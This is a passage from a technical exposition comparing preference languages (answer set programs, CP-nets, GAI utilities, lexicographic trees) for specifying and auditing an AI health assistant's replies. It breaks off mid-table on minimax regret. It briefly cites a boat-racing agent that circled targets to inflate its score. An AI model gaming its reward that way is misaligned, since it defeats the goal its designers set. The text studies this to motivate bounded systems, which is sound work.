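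Deciding whether a program has any answer set is NP-complete if no rule has "or" in its conclusion. With weak constraints, a solver can find the best answer set by answering a series of such questions. The assistant's one-level costs range from 0 to 11. A solver can test whether any reply costs at most 5, then try a lower or higher limit depending on the result, and find the minimum in at most four tests. One more test shows whether some reply with that cost includes tips. The number of tests grows with the number of digits in the costs, so it stays manageable even when the costs are large, but each test may take exponential time.

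Subset and Pareto preferences have no single lowest value to search for. In *Complex optimization in answer set programming*, Gebser, Kaminski and Schaub (2011) describe a program with five answer sets in which the aim is to avoid the facts *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*. If the solver counts these facts, one answer set is best, because it contains only *s*. Under the subset comparison, the answer sets with *p* and *q* and with *p* and *r* are also best, because no other answer set contains a proper subset of the unwanted facts in either. To decide whether a fact holds in some best answer set, a solver must then find an answer set that contains the fact and show that no other is better. This moves the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

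Brewka and colleagues prove that in asprin's general setting this decision is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even when comparing two answer sets is easy. Checking that a given answer set is optimal is co-NP-complete. The exact complexity of finding an optimal answer set is open, and asprin's loop may need exponentially many steps, though they did not see this in their experiments. CP-nets, which asprin also supports, make the problem harder because comparing two outcomes can itself require a search. With CP-nets, the complexity of finding another optimal answer set after the first rises from NP to the second level.

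Allowing "or" in the conclusions of rules also makes the basic problem harder. Leone and colleagues report that deciding whether a fact holds in some answer set then moves from NP to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even without preferences. Adding weak constraints can raise the complexity to the third level.

### asprin against dedicated systems

Brewka and colleagues compared an early version of asprin with solvers built for particular kinds of preference. Each run had a limit of 900 seconds. The table gives average times in seconds, counting runs that hit the limit as 900 seconds, with the number of such runs in brackets. The last two columns give the results when both systems had a hint about which truth value to try first for the facts that the preferences mention.

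| Preferences | Dedicated system | asprin | Dedicated, with hint | asprin, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and weights | clingo, 130 (6) | 190 (11) | 97 (5) | 130 (6) |
| Subset | metasp, 574 (130) | 93 (5) | not tested | 72 (10) |
| Partial orders, random problems | satpref, 154 (90) | 206 (108) | 44 (10) | 35 (0) |
| Partial orders, structured problems | satpref, 88 (22) | 236 (75) | 31 (18) | 43 (20) |
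| Answer set optimization | aso, 84 (14) | 89 (14) | not tested | not tested |

Support for arbitrary preferences therefore slowed asprin fairly little in most of these tests, and asprin was much faster on subset preferences. The first row probably overstates clingo's performance, because its 193 problems were ones clingo could solve within 300 seconds. Without the hint, asprin fell furthest behind clingo in three of the eight problem classes, where it found about 300 intermediate solutions on average. In one of these, timetabling, it spent only 11 percent of its time searching and most of the rest preparing the next comparison. According to Brewka and colleagues, later work largely closed the gap by translating asprin's preferences into clingo's own optimisation features.

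The test problems were also large. Timetabling problems averaged about 23,700 preference entries each, far more than the handful in the health example, so a specification's size need not prevent designers from checking it.

### Hard rules, exceptions and relations

A short program can produce thousands of entries because its rules may contain variables. Suppose the assistant must not mention a medicine that interacts with one the patient takes unless it also gives a warning:

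```
:- mentions(M), takes(N), interacts(M,N), not warns(M,N).
```

M and N stand for any medicines. With 200 medicines, this line covers 40,000 combinations, and the facts about which medicines interact can come from an existing database. A CP-net, GAI network or goal base would need separate attributes for individual medicines, and someone would have to add more whenever the hospital's list grew. The solver still has to expand the line before it searches, so the computation may be large even though the text is short.

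Exceptions are equally short. If some interactions are harmless, the designers add `not harmless(M,N)` to the conditions and list the harmless pairs as facts. Brewka combines exceptions with preferences in an example about a free afternoon. Someone prefers the cinema to the beach unless it is hot, summer days are normally hot, and rain rules out the beach. With no other information, the conclusion is the cinema. If the fact that it is summer is added, the program derives that the day is hot, and the conclusion changes to the beach. If rain is added as well, the conclusion is again the cinema, now as the second-best option.

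### What one added line can change

The same flexibility makes programs harder to review. Suppose the designers decide that a missing referral should count only in urgent cases. They use the rule for "urgent" from the beginning of this section and change the first weak constraint of the levelled version:

```
urgent :- chest_pain, not explained.
:~ urgent, not refers.  [1@3, referral]
```

For a patient with chest pain, the best reply is still the one-line instruction to call an ambulance. Months later, a colleague wants the assistant to stop asking returning patients to explain their symptoms, and adds a line elsewhere in the file:

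```
explained :- diagnosis_on_file.
```

If a patient with chest pain has a diagnosis of asthma on file, "explained" holds, so the program no longer derives "urgent" and a missing referral carries no penalty. A detailed reply with tips and no referral also meets the other preferences, because a reply without a referral should be detailed and tips suit a detailed reply. Its penalty is 0 at every level, the same as for the instruction to call an ambulance, so the solver may return either. The new line causes this even though it doesn't mention urgency or referrals and no existing line has changed.

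Adding a rule to an answer set program can remove conclusions that used to follow, so a reviewer has to trace every "not" that the new rule's conclusion might affect. In an acyclic CP-net, by contrast, adding a preference about tips cannot cancel one about referrals. In a goal base, a new goal changes only the totals of outcomes that satisfy it.

Software such as xclingo can help with the tracing. It shows which rules led to a fact and can attach a plain-language message to each. But Eiter and colleagues note that xclingo explains only facts in the answer set, and here the reviewer needs to know why "urgent" is missing. Other tools can explain why a fact is absent. Their survey identifies no method designed to explain why an answer set is optimal, which is what someone checking preferences most often wants to know.

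A solver can still find the fault if someone writes a test for it. The hospital could keep a list of tests, such as "every best reply to a patient with chest pain includes a referral", and run them after every edit. To catch this fault, the test would have to cover patients with and without a diagnosis on file. The designers could cover both cases by adding the line `{diagnosis_on_file}.` and having the solver find the best replies separately for each.

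## What the theorems say when the languages are compared

Theorists compare preference languages by expressiveness and succinctness. One language is at least as expressive as another if it can specify every ranking the other can. It is at least as succinct if it can also do so with specifications at most polynomially longer than the other's. Doubling the length of a specification doesn't matter by this standard, but going from 41 lines to a million does.

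In 2004, Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues compared logical goal languages. They found short translations between some and proved that none exist between others. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) does the same for CP-nets and their relatives, and also shows how hard it is to answer various questions in each language. "Compilation" here means translating a specification once, in advance, into a form that may be much longer but gives faster answers. *An extended knowledge compilation map* (Fargier, Mengel and Mengin, 2024) extends this comparison to GAI utilities.

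### General preference statements

Fargier and Mengin treat CP-nets as part of a larger language whose statements have this form:

if α, then w is better than w′, whatever the values of V

Here α is a logical condition, w and w′ are two settings of the same attribute or attributes, and V lists the attributes that may differ between the two outcomes. All other attributes must be equal. A row of a CP-net is a statement in which w and w′ concern a single attribute and V is empty.

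In their example of a traveller planning a holiday, "Leaving now is better than leaving next month, whatever the city and the transport" leaves two attributes free. "If leaving now, flying to city 1 is better than driving to city 3" changes two attributes at once, so it states a tradeoff directly. The health assistant needs only one statement of the second kind: if the reply is detailed, a referral without tips is better than tips without a referral. This orders the one pair that the CP-net left open and changes nothing else.

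Statements that change one attribute at a time are not always enough. Fargier and Mengin give a ranking of four outcomes that no set of such statements can express. Suppose a reply can have a formal or casual greeting and a formal or casual body, and the designers rank the combinations as follows:

1. formal greeting, formal body
2. casual greeting, casual body
3. formal greeting, casual body
4. casual greeting, formal body

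The last two replies differ in both attributes, so a single-attribute statement could compare them directly only by leaving the other attribute free. But "a formal greeting is better, whatever the body" would also put the third reply above the second, and "a casual body is better, whatever the greeting" would put the second above the first. The two can't be compared indirectly either, because no reply ranks between them.

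Allowing statements to change more attributes at once always lets the language express additional rankings. With no limit on the number of attributes, it can express any ranking, including those with ties and incomparable pairs, because a designer can list the pairs one by one.

A GAI utility ranks the four replies with a single table containing 3, 2, 1 and 0. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2012) points out that GAI utilities can represent any complete ranking, whereas acyclic CP-nets cannot represent most of them. But unlike a CP-net, a GAI utility cannot leave a pair incomparable, so neither language can express everything the other can.

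Two languages can also express the same ranking at very different lengths. Suppose a reply should pass 20 safety checks, such as asking about allergies, before it names a dose. Passing each check is better than failing it. If the reply passes all 20, naming a dose is better than leaving it out; otherwise, leaving it out is better. A list of statements can express this with 41 statements: one for each check, one for the case where all are passed, and one for each check that could fail. In a CP-net, all 20 checks are parents of the dose attribute, so its table needs 2²⁰ rows, or 1,048,576. Fargier and Mengin use an example of this form to prove that lists of statements are strictly more succinct than CP-nets.

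Free attributes save even more space. "A referral is better, whatever the values of the other ten attributes" takes one line. If that is the whole specification, a designer working without free attributes needs a separate statement for every way the other attributes might differ between the two replies, which comes to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, statements.

### Lexicographic preference trees

A lexicographic preference tree ranks outcomes by comparing their attributes in order of importance. Each node holds one or more attributes and a table that ranks their values, and this ranking may depend on the values of attributes higher up. To compare two outcomes, a program starts at the root and moves down to the first node where they differ. The better outcome is the one whose values rank higher in that node's table.

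The assistant's tree has referral at the root, then length, then tips, with the same five rows as the CP-net. The two replies that the CP-net left unordered, (R, D, ¬T) and (¬R, D, T), differ at the root, so the one with the referral ranks higher. The tree orders all eight replies completely, in the same order as the answer set program with three priority levels.

Comparison is fast because the program goes down the tree at most once, stopping at the first attribute on which the two outcomes differ. With a CP-net, it can't stop at the first difference, because a chain of flips may have to change the same attribute several times.

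In exchange, trees lose the ability to express tradeoffs between nodes. No number of minor criteria can make up for a missing referral, which suits the hospital, but a train passenger who would pay slightly more to avoid a smoking car cannot express that preference if smoking and fare have separate nodes. A designer can put both attributes in one node and rank every combination of their values, but the node's table doubles in length with each yes/no attribute, and a node that contains all the attributes is a list of all the outcomes. The order of importance can also differ from branch to branch, but a tree with such differences can grow exponentially.

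Limiting trees to one attribute per node excludes many rankings. Two yes/no attributes give four outcomes, which can be ranked without ties in 24 ways. CP-nets express 8 of these rankings exactly, trees with one attribute per node express 16, and GAI utilities express all 24. The 8 that the trees miss are all versions of the greeting example with the values or attributes relabelled.

Trees can also be useful for specifications written in other languages. Fargier and Mengin define a class of specifications whose preferences are respected by some tree with at most k attributes in each node. Such a specification is always consistent, and for a fixed k a program can sort a list of outcomes in polynomial time without placing a worse one above a better one. Every acyclic CP-net belongs to the class with k = 1. For general statements, though, checking whether a specification belongs to the class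 is co-NP-complete.

### Questions and their costs

The table gives the worst-case difficulty of five questions. Two specifications count as equivalent if they produce the same ranking.

| Language | Score one outcome | Compare two | Find a best outcome | Test consistency | Test equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-net without cycles | undefined | NP-hard | linear time | always consistent | polynomial |
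| CP-net with cycles | undefined | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard | PSPACE-complete | polynomial if both are consistent |
| General preference statements | undefined | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Lexicographic tree | position in the ranking only, polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | co-NP-hard |
| GAI tables | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | always consistent | co-NP-complete |
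| Weighted goals (summed) | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | always consistent | co-NP-complete |
| Answer set program with weak constraints, no "or" in conclusions | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-complete | co-NP-hard |

In the rows for CP-nets with cycles and general statements, a "best" outcome is one that no other outcome beats. An answer set program is "consistent" if it has at least one answer set. Gimenez and Mengin add that finding the best completion of a partly fixed outcome takes polynomial time for trees, as it does for acyclic CP-nets.

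The last column matters when someone wants to know whether editing a specification changed its ranking. For CP-nets, a program can check this by removing parents that make no difference and then comparing the tables, but only if both nets are consistent. Two nets that cycle through the same four outcomes in opposite directions have different tables, but both imply that each outcome is better than itself and so treat all four alike.

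For general statements, testing whether two specifications are equivalent is at least as hard as comparing two outcomes. This is because one can check whether a specification already ranks one outcome at least as high as another by adding that preference as a new statement and testing whether the ranking has changed. Lexicographic trees are hard to test for equivalence because the conditions in their tables can be arbitrary logical formulas, and it is hard to tell whether two formulas mean the same thing. Fargier and Mengin note that the problem becomes easy if the conditions must follow a standard form.

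It is easy to check whether two GAI specifications give every outcome the same utility, because fixing a reference outcome makes the tables unique. Checking whether they give the same ranking is much harder. Bigot and colleagues describe a ranking with two quite different GAI forms, neither of which can be broken into smaller tables, so there is no single standard form to convert to.

A short argument shows that the problem is co-NP-hard. It starts with the clause tables from the GAI section, which add up to the number of true clauses in a formula, and adds an attribute that can switch them all off. A second new attribute is worth m − ½ points in one utility and m + ½ in the other, where m is the number of clauses. The two utilities rank some pair of outcomes differently only if an outcome can earn all m clause points, which is possible exactly when the formula has a solution. So a team that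 changes one weight by a single point may have no quick way to confirm that the ranking is unchanged.

### Training and auditing

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each reply that the policy writes. GAI tables, weighted goals and weak constraints on a single level provide one after a quick pass through the specification, but a CP-net provides none. Sorting is easy for acyclic CP-nets, so developers could sort the replies to each prompt and reward them by position. However, this would leave the order of incomparable replies to the sorting program and make a reply's reward depend on which other replies were in the batch. A lexicographic tree avoids both problems if it ranks every pair. Fargier and Mengin show that a program can count in polynomial time how many outcomes beat a given one. For the assistant, this count gives each reply a fixed number from 0 to 7.

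An auditor asks about all possible replies, including ones the policy has never written. Checking whether a reply without a referral can ever outrank one with a referral requires a search, and checking whether yesterday's edit changed any ranking requires an equivalence test. Both are hard in the worst case for the numerical languages, so the languages that are easiest to train on are generally harder to audit. Acyclic CP-nets are harder to train on, but it is easy to find their best outcome and to test whether two of them are equivalent. Lexicographic trees do well on nearly everything in the table, but they suit only designers who can do without most tradeoffs.

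These labels describe the worst case, and a particular specification may be much easier. For GAI networks, the time needed to find the best outcome grows exponentially only with the size of the largest cluster, as Ben Amor, Dubois and colleagues note in *Graphical Models for Preference Representation* (2016), so a specification with hundreds of attributes may still be easy to search if its clusters are small. In the asprin experiments, solvers also handled many specifications with thousands of preference entries. The designers of a safety-critical specification could keep it in an easy class, for example by limiting how many tables share an attribute or form loops, and have software check this after every edit.

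### Checking neural networks is also hard

The usual formal question about a neural network is whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits. This is called reachability. For a simple scoring network, an example is whether any input in a given range scores above 5.

Such a network computes weighted sums and passes many of them through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Without ReLU, the network is a linear function, and linear programming answers the question in polynomial time. Each ReLU has two cases, depending on whether its input is positive. Fixing the case for every ReLU makes the network linear again, but with 50 ReLUs there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases.

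*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the hardness to the number of ReLU units. The problem remains NP-complete even if the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. The original proof used networks in which some units output their sums without a ReLU. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that these units are unnecessary in all but the last layer, because two ReLU units can replace each of them using the identity z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) states that practical applications easily meet the conditions for hardness.

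Written specifications therefore have an advantage over reward models in size but not in complexity class. A specification may have a few dozen lines, while a reward model can have billions of weights. The auditor's question is also easier to state for a specification, since "the reply refers the person to emergency care" is a single attribute in the assistant's specification. To ask the same question about a reward model, the auditor would have to describe every text that makes such a referral as a condition on the network's numerical inputs, and nobody knows how to do that. But if a neural network decides whether a reply contains a referral, the same difficulty applies to that network, and a proof about the specification doesn't rule out the network's mistakes.

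### Turning a CP-net into penalties

Developers who want to train on a CP-net can convert it into a numerical specification. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) translates acyclic CP-nets into soft constraints, which assign penalties to combinations of values. For yes/no attributes, an attribute adds its weight to an outcome's penalty if it has the worse value in the relevant row. An attribute without children has weight 1. Any other attribute's weight is the sum of its children's weights, each multiplied by the number of values that child can take. These weights make each attribute dominate its children, as in a UCP-net.

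For the assistant, tips have a weight of 1, length has 2 and referral has 4. The reply R, D, ¬T has a penalty of 2 + 1 = 3, and ¬R, D, T has a penalty of 4, so the reply with the referral ranks higher. If no attribute has more than a fixed number of parents, the translation takes polynomial time, and comparing two outcomes afterwards requires only addition.

Domshlak and colleagues prove that the penalties preserve every preference in the net. However, the translation loses the distinction between preferences that someone stated and gaps that the method filled. In their example, A and B are independent attributes, the preference about C depends on both, and the preference about D depends on C. The weights for A, B, C and D are 4, 4, 2 and 1. The net leaves 20 of the 120 pairs of outcomes incomparable. The penalties put 16 of these in a definite order and make the other 4 equal, but the scores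 don't distinguish those 16 pairs from the 100 that the net ordered.

Their second method compares outcomes by priority instead of adding penalties. They state that it also preserves the net's order but omit the proof, and the definition they print does not preserve it, because it keeps only the most important violation of each outcome. All four of the assistant's replies without a referral would tie, though the net ranks them. This is the drowning effect from possibilistic logic again. Comparing complete lists of violations would fix this, but would also impose an order on all 20 open pairs in their example. Domshlak and colleagues consider ties more reasonable than an arbitrary order because ties leave the choice to the user. In training there is no user to make that choice, though a tie at least doesn't push the policy either way.

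The penalties also specify how much worse one outcome is than another, which the net does not. In a chain of 30 yes/no attributes, the weights double at each step, so the top attribute gets a weight of about 537 million. Even the assistant's modest weights can have unwanted effects. Suppose one policy always refers the person briefly but adds unwanted tips, for an average penalty of 1. Another gives the best reply four times out of five, but the fifth time it gives detailed advice with tips and no referral. Its average penalty is 4/5, or 0.8, so training would favour it, even though the net ranks every reply from the first policy above the one that omits the referral. A weight of 6 for the referral would reverse the result and still respect every row of the net. The rows cannot determine the right weight, because they compare single replies and don't specify how often a policy may produce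 a bad one.

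## Comparing and merging CP-nets as ethical standards

A CP-net can record an ethical standard as well as a person's preferences. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) start from systems that reach their goals in ways nobody wanted, such as an agent in a boat-racing game that circled the same targets to raise its score. They want AI systems to find their own solutions within a boundary set by ethical principles. Ethical principles rank possible decisions, as preferences do, so Rossi and Mattei think it is reasonable to write both in the same language. A program can then measure how far a person's preferences depart from the standard. Rossi, Mattei, Loreggia and Venable developed this idea in papers from 2018 onward. In *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to go as fast as possible and doesn't mind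 running over small animals.

### Counting disagreements

Suppose a hospital writes a standard for its health assistant with two attributes, whether the reply names a medicine (M) and whether it warns about interactions (W). Naming a medicine is better than not naming one. A warning is better if the reply names a medicine, and no warning is better if it doesn't. This net ranks all four replies, from best to worst: (M, W), (M, ¬W), (¬M, ¬W), (¬M, W).

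One patient also wants the assistant to name a medicine but never wants a warning. The patient's net ranks (M, ¬W) first and (¬M, W) last, and leaves the other two outcomes incomparable.

To measure the distance between two nets, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, go through every pair of outcomes and add:

- 0 if both nets order the pair the same way, or both leave it open
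- 1 if they order it in opposite ways
- p if one net orders it and the other leaves it open, where p is at least 0.5 and less than 1

Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one net orders gives a result between 0 and 1. For complete rankings, this is the Kendall tau distance, a standard count of the pairs on which two rankings differ. The lower limit on p ensures that going from one net to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Two nets that order a pair in opposite ways are 1 apart on it, and a net that leaves the pair unordered is p away from each. If p were 0.4, the route through that third net would have length 0.8, less than the direct distance of 1.

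With p = 0.5, the value in their experiments, the hospital and the patient compare as follows:

| Pair | Hospital prefers | Patient prefers | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (M, W) and (M, ¬W) | (M, W) | (M, ¬W) | 1 |
| (M, W) and (¬M, ¬W) | (M, W) | neither | 0.5 |
| (M, W) and (¬M, W) | (M, W) | (M, W) | 0 |
| (M, ¬W) and (¬M, ¬W) | (M, ¬W) | (M, ¬W) | 0 |
| (M, ¬W) and (¬M, W) | (M, ¬W) | (M, ¬W) | 0 |
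| (¬M, ¬W) and (¬M, W) | (¬M, ¬W) | (¬M, ¬W) | 0 |

The total is 1.5 out of 6, so the distance is 0.25.

### Approximating the distance

Thirty yes/no attributes give more than 500 quadrillion pairs of outcomes, and checking whether a net orders even one pair can be hard. Loreggia and colleagues conjecture that computing the exact distance between two nets is intractable. They also offer a proof that even recognising a distance of zero is hard, but two nets are at distance zero only if they are equivalent, which is easy to check for the acyclic nets in the paper.

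They propose two approximations, O-CPD and I-CPD, which compare tables instead of outcomes. Both give each attribute the same parents in the two nets, repeating rows where necessary, and then add up a weight for every row that differs. The weight estimates how many pairs of outcomes the row affects. The hospital's and the patient's nets differ only in the row about warnings in replies that name a medicine, and O-CPD gives a distance of 1/6, or about 0.17. It counts the reversed pair but misses the half point for the pair that the patient's net leaves unranked.

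O-CPD works only when a single order of the attributes puts parents before children in both nets. I-CPD does not have this restriction, and the later papers treat it as the best existing approximation.

Loreggia and colleagues tested both approximations on randomly generated nets, 1,000 for each size from two to nine yes/no attributes. With nine attributes, the exact distance took about 33 seconds to compute, and either approximation took 27 milliseconds. They checked how often each approximation was wrong about which of two nets was closer to a third. When the nets shared an attribute order, O-CPD was wrong about 9 percent of the time and I-CPD about 13 percent. They report that the average error never exceeds 10 percent, but their formula lets overestimates and underestimates cancel, so the typical error may be larger. They used random nets because they lacked real data, and people's preferences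 may be easier or harder to compare.

### From a distance to a decision

Rossi and Mattei describe the decision procedure:

1. Measure the distance between the person's net and the ethical standard.
2. If it is below a threshold, follow the person's preferences.
3. Otherwise, go down the person's ranking until a decision is close enough to the standard. A second threshold, on the distance between decisions, sets what counts as close enough.

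The patient above is at 0.25, so the assistant can name a medicine without a warning if the threshold is 0.3, but must go on to step 3 if it is 0.2. Suppose the distance between decisions is the number of attributes on which a reply differs from the standard's best reply. If the second threshold allows one difference, the assistant stops immediately at the patient's first choice, which lacks only the warning. It adds the warning only if the threshold allows no differences.

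The same four researchers ran experiments on the procedure in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018). They report that the quality of decisions, judged by the person's own preferences, "does not significantly degrade" when the decisions conform to the ethical principles. This measures how much people give up, but it is weak evidence that the standard works, since people would also give up little under a loose threshold that barely changed their decisions.

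Slides by Rossi describe an alternative that needs no threshold. It merges the two nets and gives priority to the moral order, so preferences count only where they are consistent with it. The patient would then always get the warning. But because the hospital's net ranks every reply, the patient would have nothing left to decide. Under this rule, a standard meant to limit people's choices without replacing them has to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

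### A neural network that estimates the distance

In *CPMetric*, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate the distance between two nets from their graphs and tables. They generated 1,000 random nets for most sizes from three to seven attributes, trained the network on pairs drawn from 90 percent of them, and tested it on pairs from the rest. They used the slow exact calculation to get the correct answers for training. The table gives results for a version with pretrained encoders, and the times are for judging which of two nets is closer to a third.

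| Attributes | Average error, CPMetric | Average error, I-CPD | Time, CPMetric | Time, I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.09 ms | 0.69 ms |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.10 ms | 1.85 ms |
| 7 | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.14 ms | 4.65 ms |

In another test, the network assigned each distance to one of ten equal bands. The paper says the network's F-score, a measure of accuracy, was above 70 percent for every number of attributes, but its results show at most 69 percent for seven. With seven attributes, the best version was off by an average of 0.33 of a band, almost the same as I-CPD.

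CPMetric's network is opaque, even though the two nets it compares are readable. A reader can't tell why it assigns a patient a distance of 0.24 rather than 0.26, which determines whether the standard applies when the threshold is 0.25. With I-CPD, a reader can trace the result to particular rows. Random nets also rarely agree closely, so the network's training data included few examples of the small distances that a strict threshold would depend on.

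In return, CPMetric saves less than five milliseconds at seven attributes. It may not extend to much larger nets, because its input lists a preference for every attribute under every combination of the other attributes' values, which is about 16 billion entries for 30 attributes. A developer could instead use I-CPD and calculate the exact distance for small nets near the threshold.

Loreggia and colleagues see combining deep learning with logical reasoning as a strength, and hope it will produce systems that are accountable and can explain themselves. That could happen if the logic checked the network's output, but in CPMetric the network's output determines which written rules the system follows.

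### Merging several people's standards

A hospital's standard has to combine the views of several people. Ali, Yang and Zilles (2023), in *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*, look for the single net that best represents many. They measure disagreement using only swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in one attribute, and add up the swaps that the merged net orders differently from each person's net. A single table row determines the order of each swap, so a program can merge the tables one attribute at a time. The best merged table for an attribute includes every parent that appears in anyone's table for it, and gives the majority preference for each combination of the parents' values.

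That table can be enormous. Suppose each of 21 people wants a detailed reply if a particular attribute is present and a brief one otherwise, with a different attribute for each person. Their tables have 42 rows in total. The majority wants detail exactly when at least 11 of the 21 attributes are present, and a CP-net needs 2²¹ (2,097,152) rows to express this.

The number of people causes this growth. For a fixed number, such as a committee of three, merging takes polynomial time. (Ali and colleagues say linear time, but three tables of 32 rows with no parents in common can require a merged table of 32,768.)

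For larger groups, a simple approximation is to use the net of the person who has the least total disagreement with everyone else. The total is then always less than twice the minimum, which is the total for the ideal net. The person closest to the ideal net is no further from it than the average person, so everyone's distances to that person, measured through the ideal net, add up to at most twice the minimum.

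No method that picks one person's table can guarantee a factor better than 2. Suppose four doctors decide whether a reply should include a warning, depending on two yes/no attributes. Each wants a warning in three of the four cases, and each makes an exception for a different case. A table that always warns differs from each doctor's table in one case, for a total of 4. Any one doctor's table differs from each of the other three in two cases, for a total of 6. With ten attributes and 1,024 doctors, each with a different exception, the totals are 1,024 and 2,046.

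Ali and colleagues improve on this with an algorithm that keeps only each person's choice of parents, finds the best table for each choice, and outputs the best of those tables. It finds "always warn" in the example, runs in polynomial time and never does worse than choosing one person's table. In 2023, it was not known whether the algorithm always stays within a factor of 4/3 of the minimum. In *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets*, Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025) prove that even choosing the best person's table achieves this ratio when every attribute has at most one parent, but they leave the general case open.

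A merged net with the least disagreement can still be inconsistent, as with these three doctors:

| | Preferred length | Tips |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | detailed | tips if detailed, none if brief |
| Doctor 2 | brief with tips, detailed without | tips |
| Doctor 3 | brief with tips, detailed without | no tips |
| Majority | brief with tips, detailed without | tips if detailed, none if brief |

Each doctor's net is acyclic and consistent. Taking the majority preference on each attribute gives the cyclic net from the section on CP-nets, which ranks a reply above itself. This can't happen if the doctors first agree on an order of the attributes and let each preference depend only on earlier attributes, but that limits which views they can express.

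### Gravity, attributes and thresholds

Another patient might want a warning in every reply, even one that names no medicine. This patient's preferences are also at a distance of 0.25 from the hospital's standard. No threshold on the distance can separate this patient, who merely reads an unnecessary sentence, from the one who never wants warnings and may take a dangerous combination of drugs.

O-CPD gives some disagreements more weight than others. If two nets disagree about the first attribute in the order, the distance is at least one half. But the weight depends on an attribute's position, not on how much harm a disagreement could do. Suppose the hospital adds a preference for a formal tone, with no arrows to or from the other attributes. A patient who disagrees only about tone is at a distance of 4/7 from the hospital if tone comes first in the order and 1/7 if it comes last, and both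 orders are valid. The exact distance doesn't depend on this arbitrary choice, but it puts the patient who prefers a casual tone farther from the hospital (0.36) than the one who rejects warnings (0.20). Designers could weight disagreements by how serious they are, but they would then have to supply numbers, which CP-nets otherwise don't require.

The distance also requires both nets to have the same attributes. If a driver has never thought about animals, someone must add an attribute for animals to the driver's net, and the preference they enter changes the distance. Circumstances may need attributes too. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) represents one person's view of queue-jumping as a CP-net with attributes for whether the scene is an airport and whether the person is on time. A standard that applies only in emergencies would need similar attributes, and so would every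 net compared with it.

The thresholds are also value judgements, since raising the first from 0.2 to 0.3 changes whether the patient who rejects warnings gets a warning. Rossi and Mattei give no rule for choosing them. They ask who should decide the ethical boundary, and note that principles differ between cultures and change over time. They propose a wide discussion that includes the people affected. They also acknowledge that CP-nets have limited expressive power and ask whether more expressive logics could replace them.

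None of these papers describes a deployed system that uses the procedure. Loreggia and colleagues cite uses of CP-nets in product recommendation and web services, but not as ethical standards. Applying the procedure to a language model would also be difficult because whatever the model has learned to prefer is in a neural network, not in tables. Rossi and Mattei ask how to measure the deviation between a learned goal and written rules, but leave the question open.

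## Studies of asking people and learning from their choices

Algorithms that score, search or check a specification need a complete one to start with. Someone has to supply it, either by answering questions about their preferences or by making choices from which a program can infer those preferences.

### Comparisons, gambles and local questions

The simplest question to ask a person is which of two replies is better. Answers to such questions are enough to build a CP-net, because each table row for a yes/no attribute records one comparison. GAI tables and weighted goals also require numbers for how strong each preference is. Decision theorists measure these with the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, the utility of the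 guaranteed outcome is the value of p at which the person is indifferent between the two options.

The health assistant's utilities run from 0 to 11, and the detailed reply with a referral and no tips is worth 8. Designers with these preferences should be indifferent between that reply and the lottery when the lottery has an 8/11 chance, or about 0.73, of producing the one-line instruction to call an ambulance. Few people could name that figure, so Braziunas and Boutilier ask only whether someone would take the certain outcome at a given p. A "yes" at 0.6 and a "no" at 0.8 place the reply's utility between 60% and 80% of the maximum.

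Long descriptions are a bigger obstacle. A standard gamble involves three complete outcomes, so in the car-rental problem with 26 attributes, a person would have to take in 78 values. Gonzales and Perny's procedure for GAI networks relied on questions about complete outcomes. In 2005, Braziunas and Boutilier replaced most of these questions with local queries. A local query describes the attributes in one table and holds their neighbours at reference values. Neighbours are the attributes that share some other table with them. The remaining attributes can take any values, as long as those values are the same in every option.

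Suppose the health assistant's designers have added nine minor criteria, each with its own table. A local query about referral and length would read:

> Assume that the reply has no tips and that everything else is the same. Would you rather have a detailed reply with a referral for certain, or a 60 percent chance of a brief reply with a referral and a 40 percent chance of a brief reply without one?

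Without tips, these replies are worth 8, 11 and 1. The lottery is worth 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 1 = 7, so the designers should choose the certain reply. They would be indifferent at p = 0.7. The nine minor criteria don't affect this choice because they add the same amount to all three replies, but tips do because their value depends on the reply's length. If the designers imagined tips in every reply, the values would be 9, 10 and 0, and the designers would be indifferent at p = 0.9.

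Local answers put each table on its own scale from 0 to 1. To combine the scales, a program needs the utilities of two complete outcomes per table, one with the table's best entry and one with its worst, both with reference values everywhere else. The 13 tables of the car-rental problem require 26 such utilities. The program can then calculate the values of outcomes nobody was asked about. A detailed reply with a referral is worth 8 without tips, and tips add 1 to a detailed reply without a referral, so a detailed reply with both should be worth 9. This assumes that referrals and tips do not interact, and the local answers would not show it if they did.

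Gambles also measure some preferences badly. A designer might refuse any lottery that risks leaving out a referral. The program would then set p to 1, rating a detailed referral as highly as a brief one. But the designer may prefer the brief one and be unwilling to risk a patient's safety to get it.

### Minimax regret

A program can often make a good decision before it has all the numbers. Suppose replies must be detailed and there is room for a referral or tips, but not both. The designers' answers so far show that a referral adds between 4 and 10 points, and tips between 1 and 6.

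| Choice | Worst case | Loss in that case |
|---|---|---|
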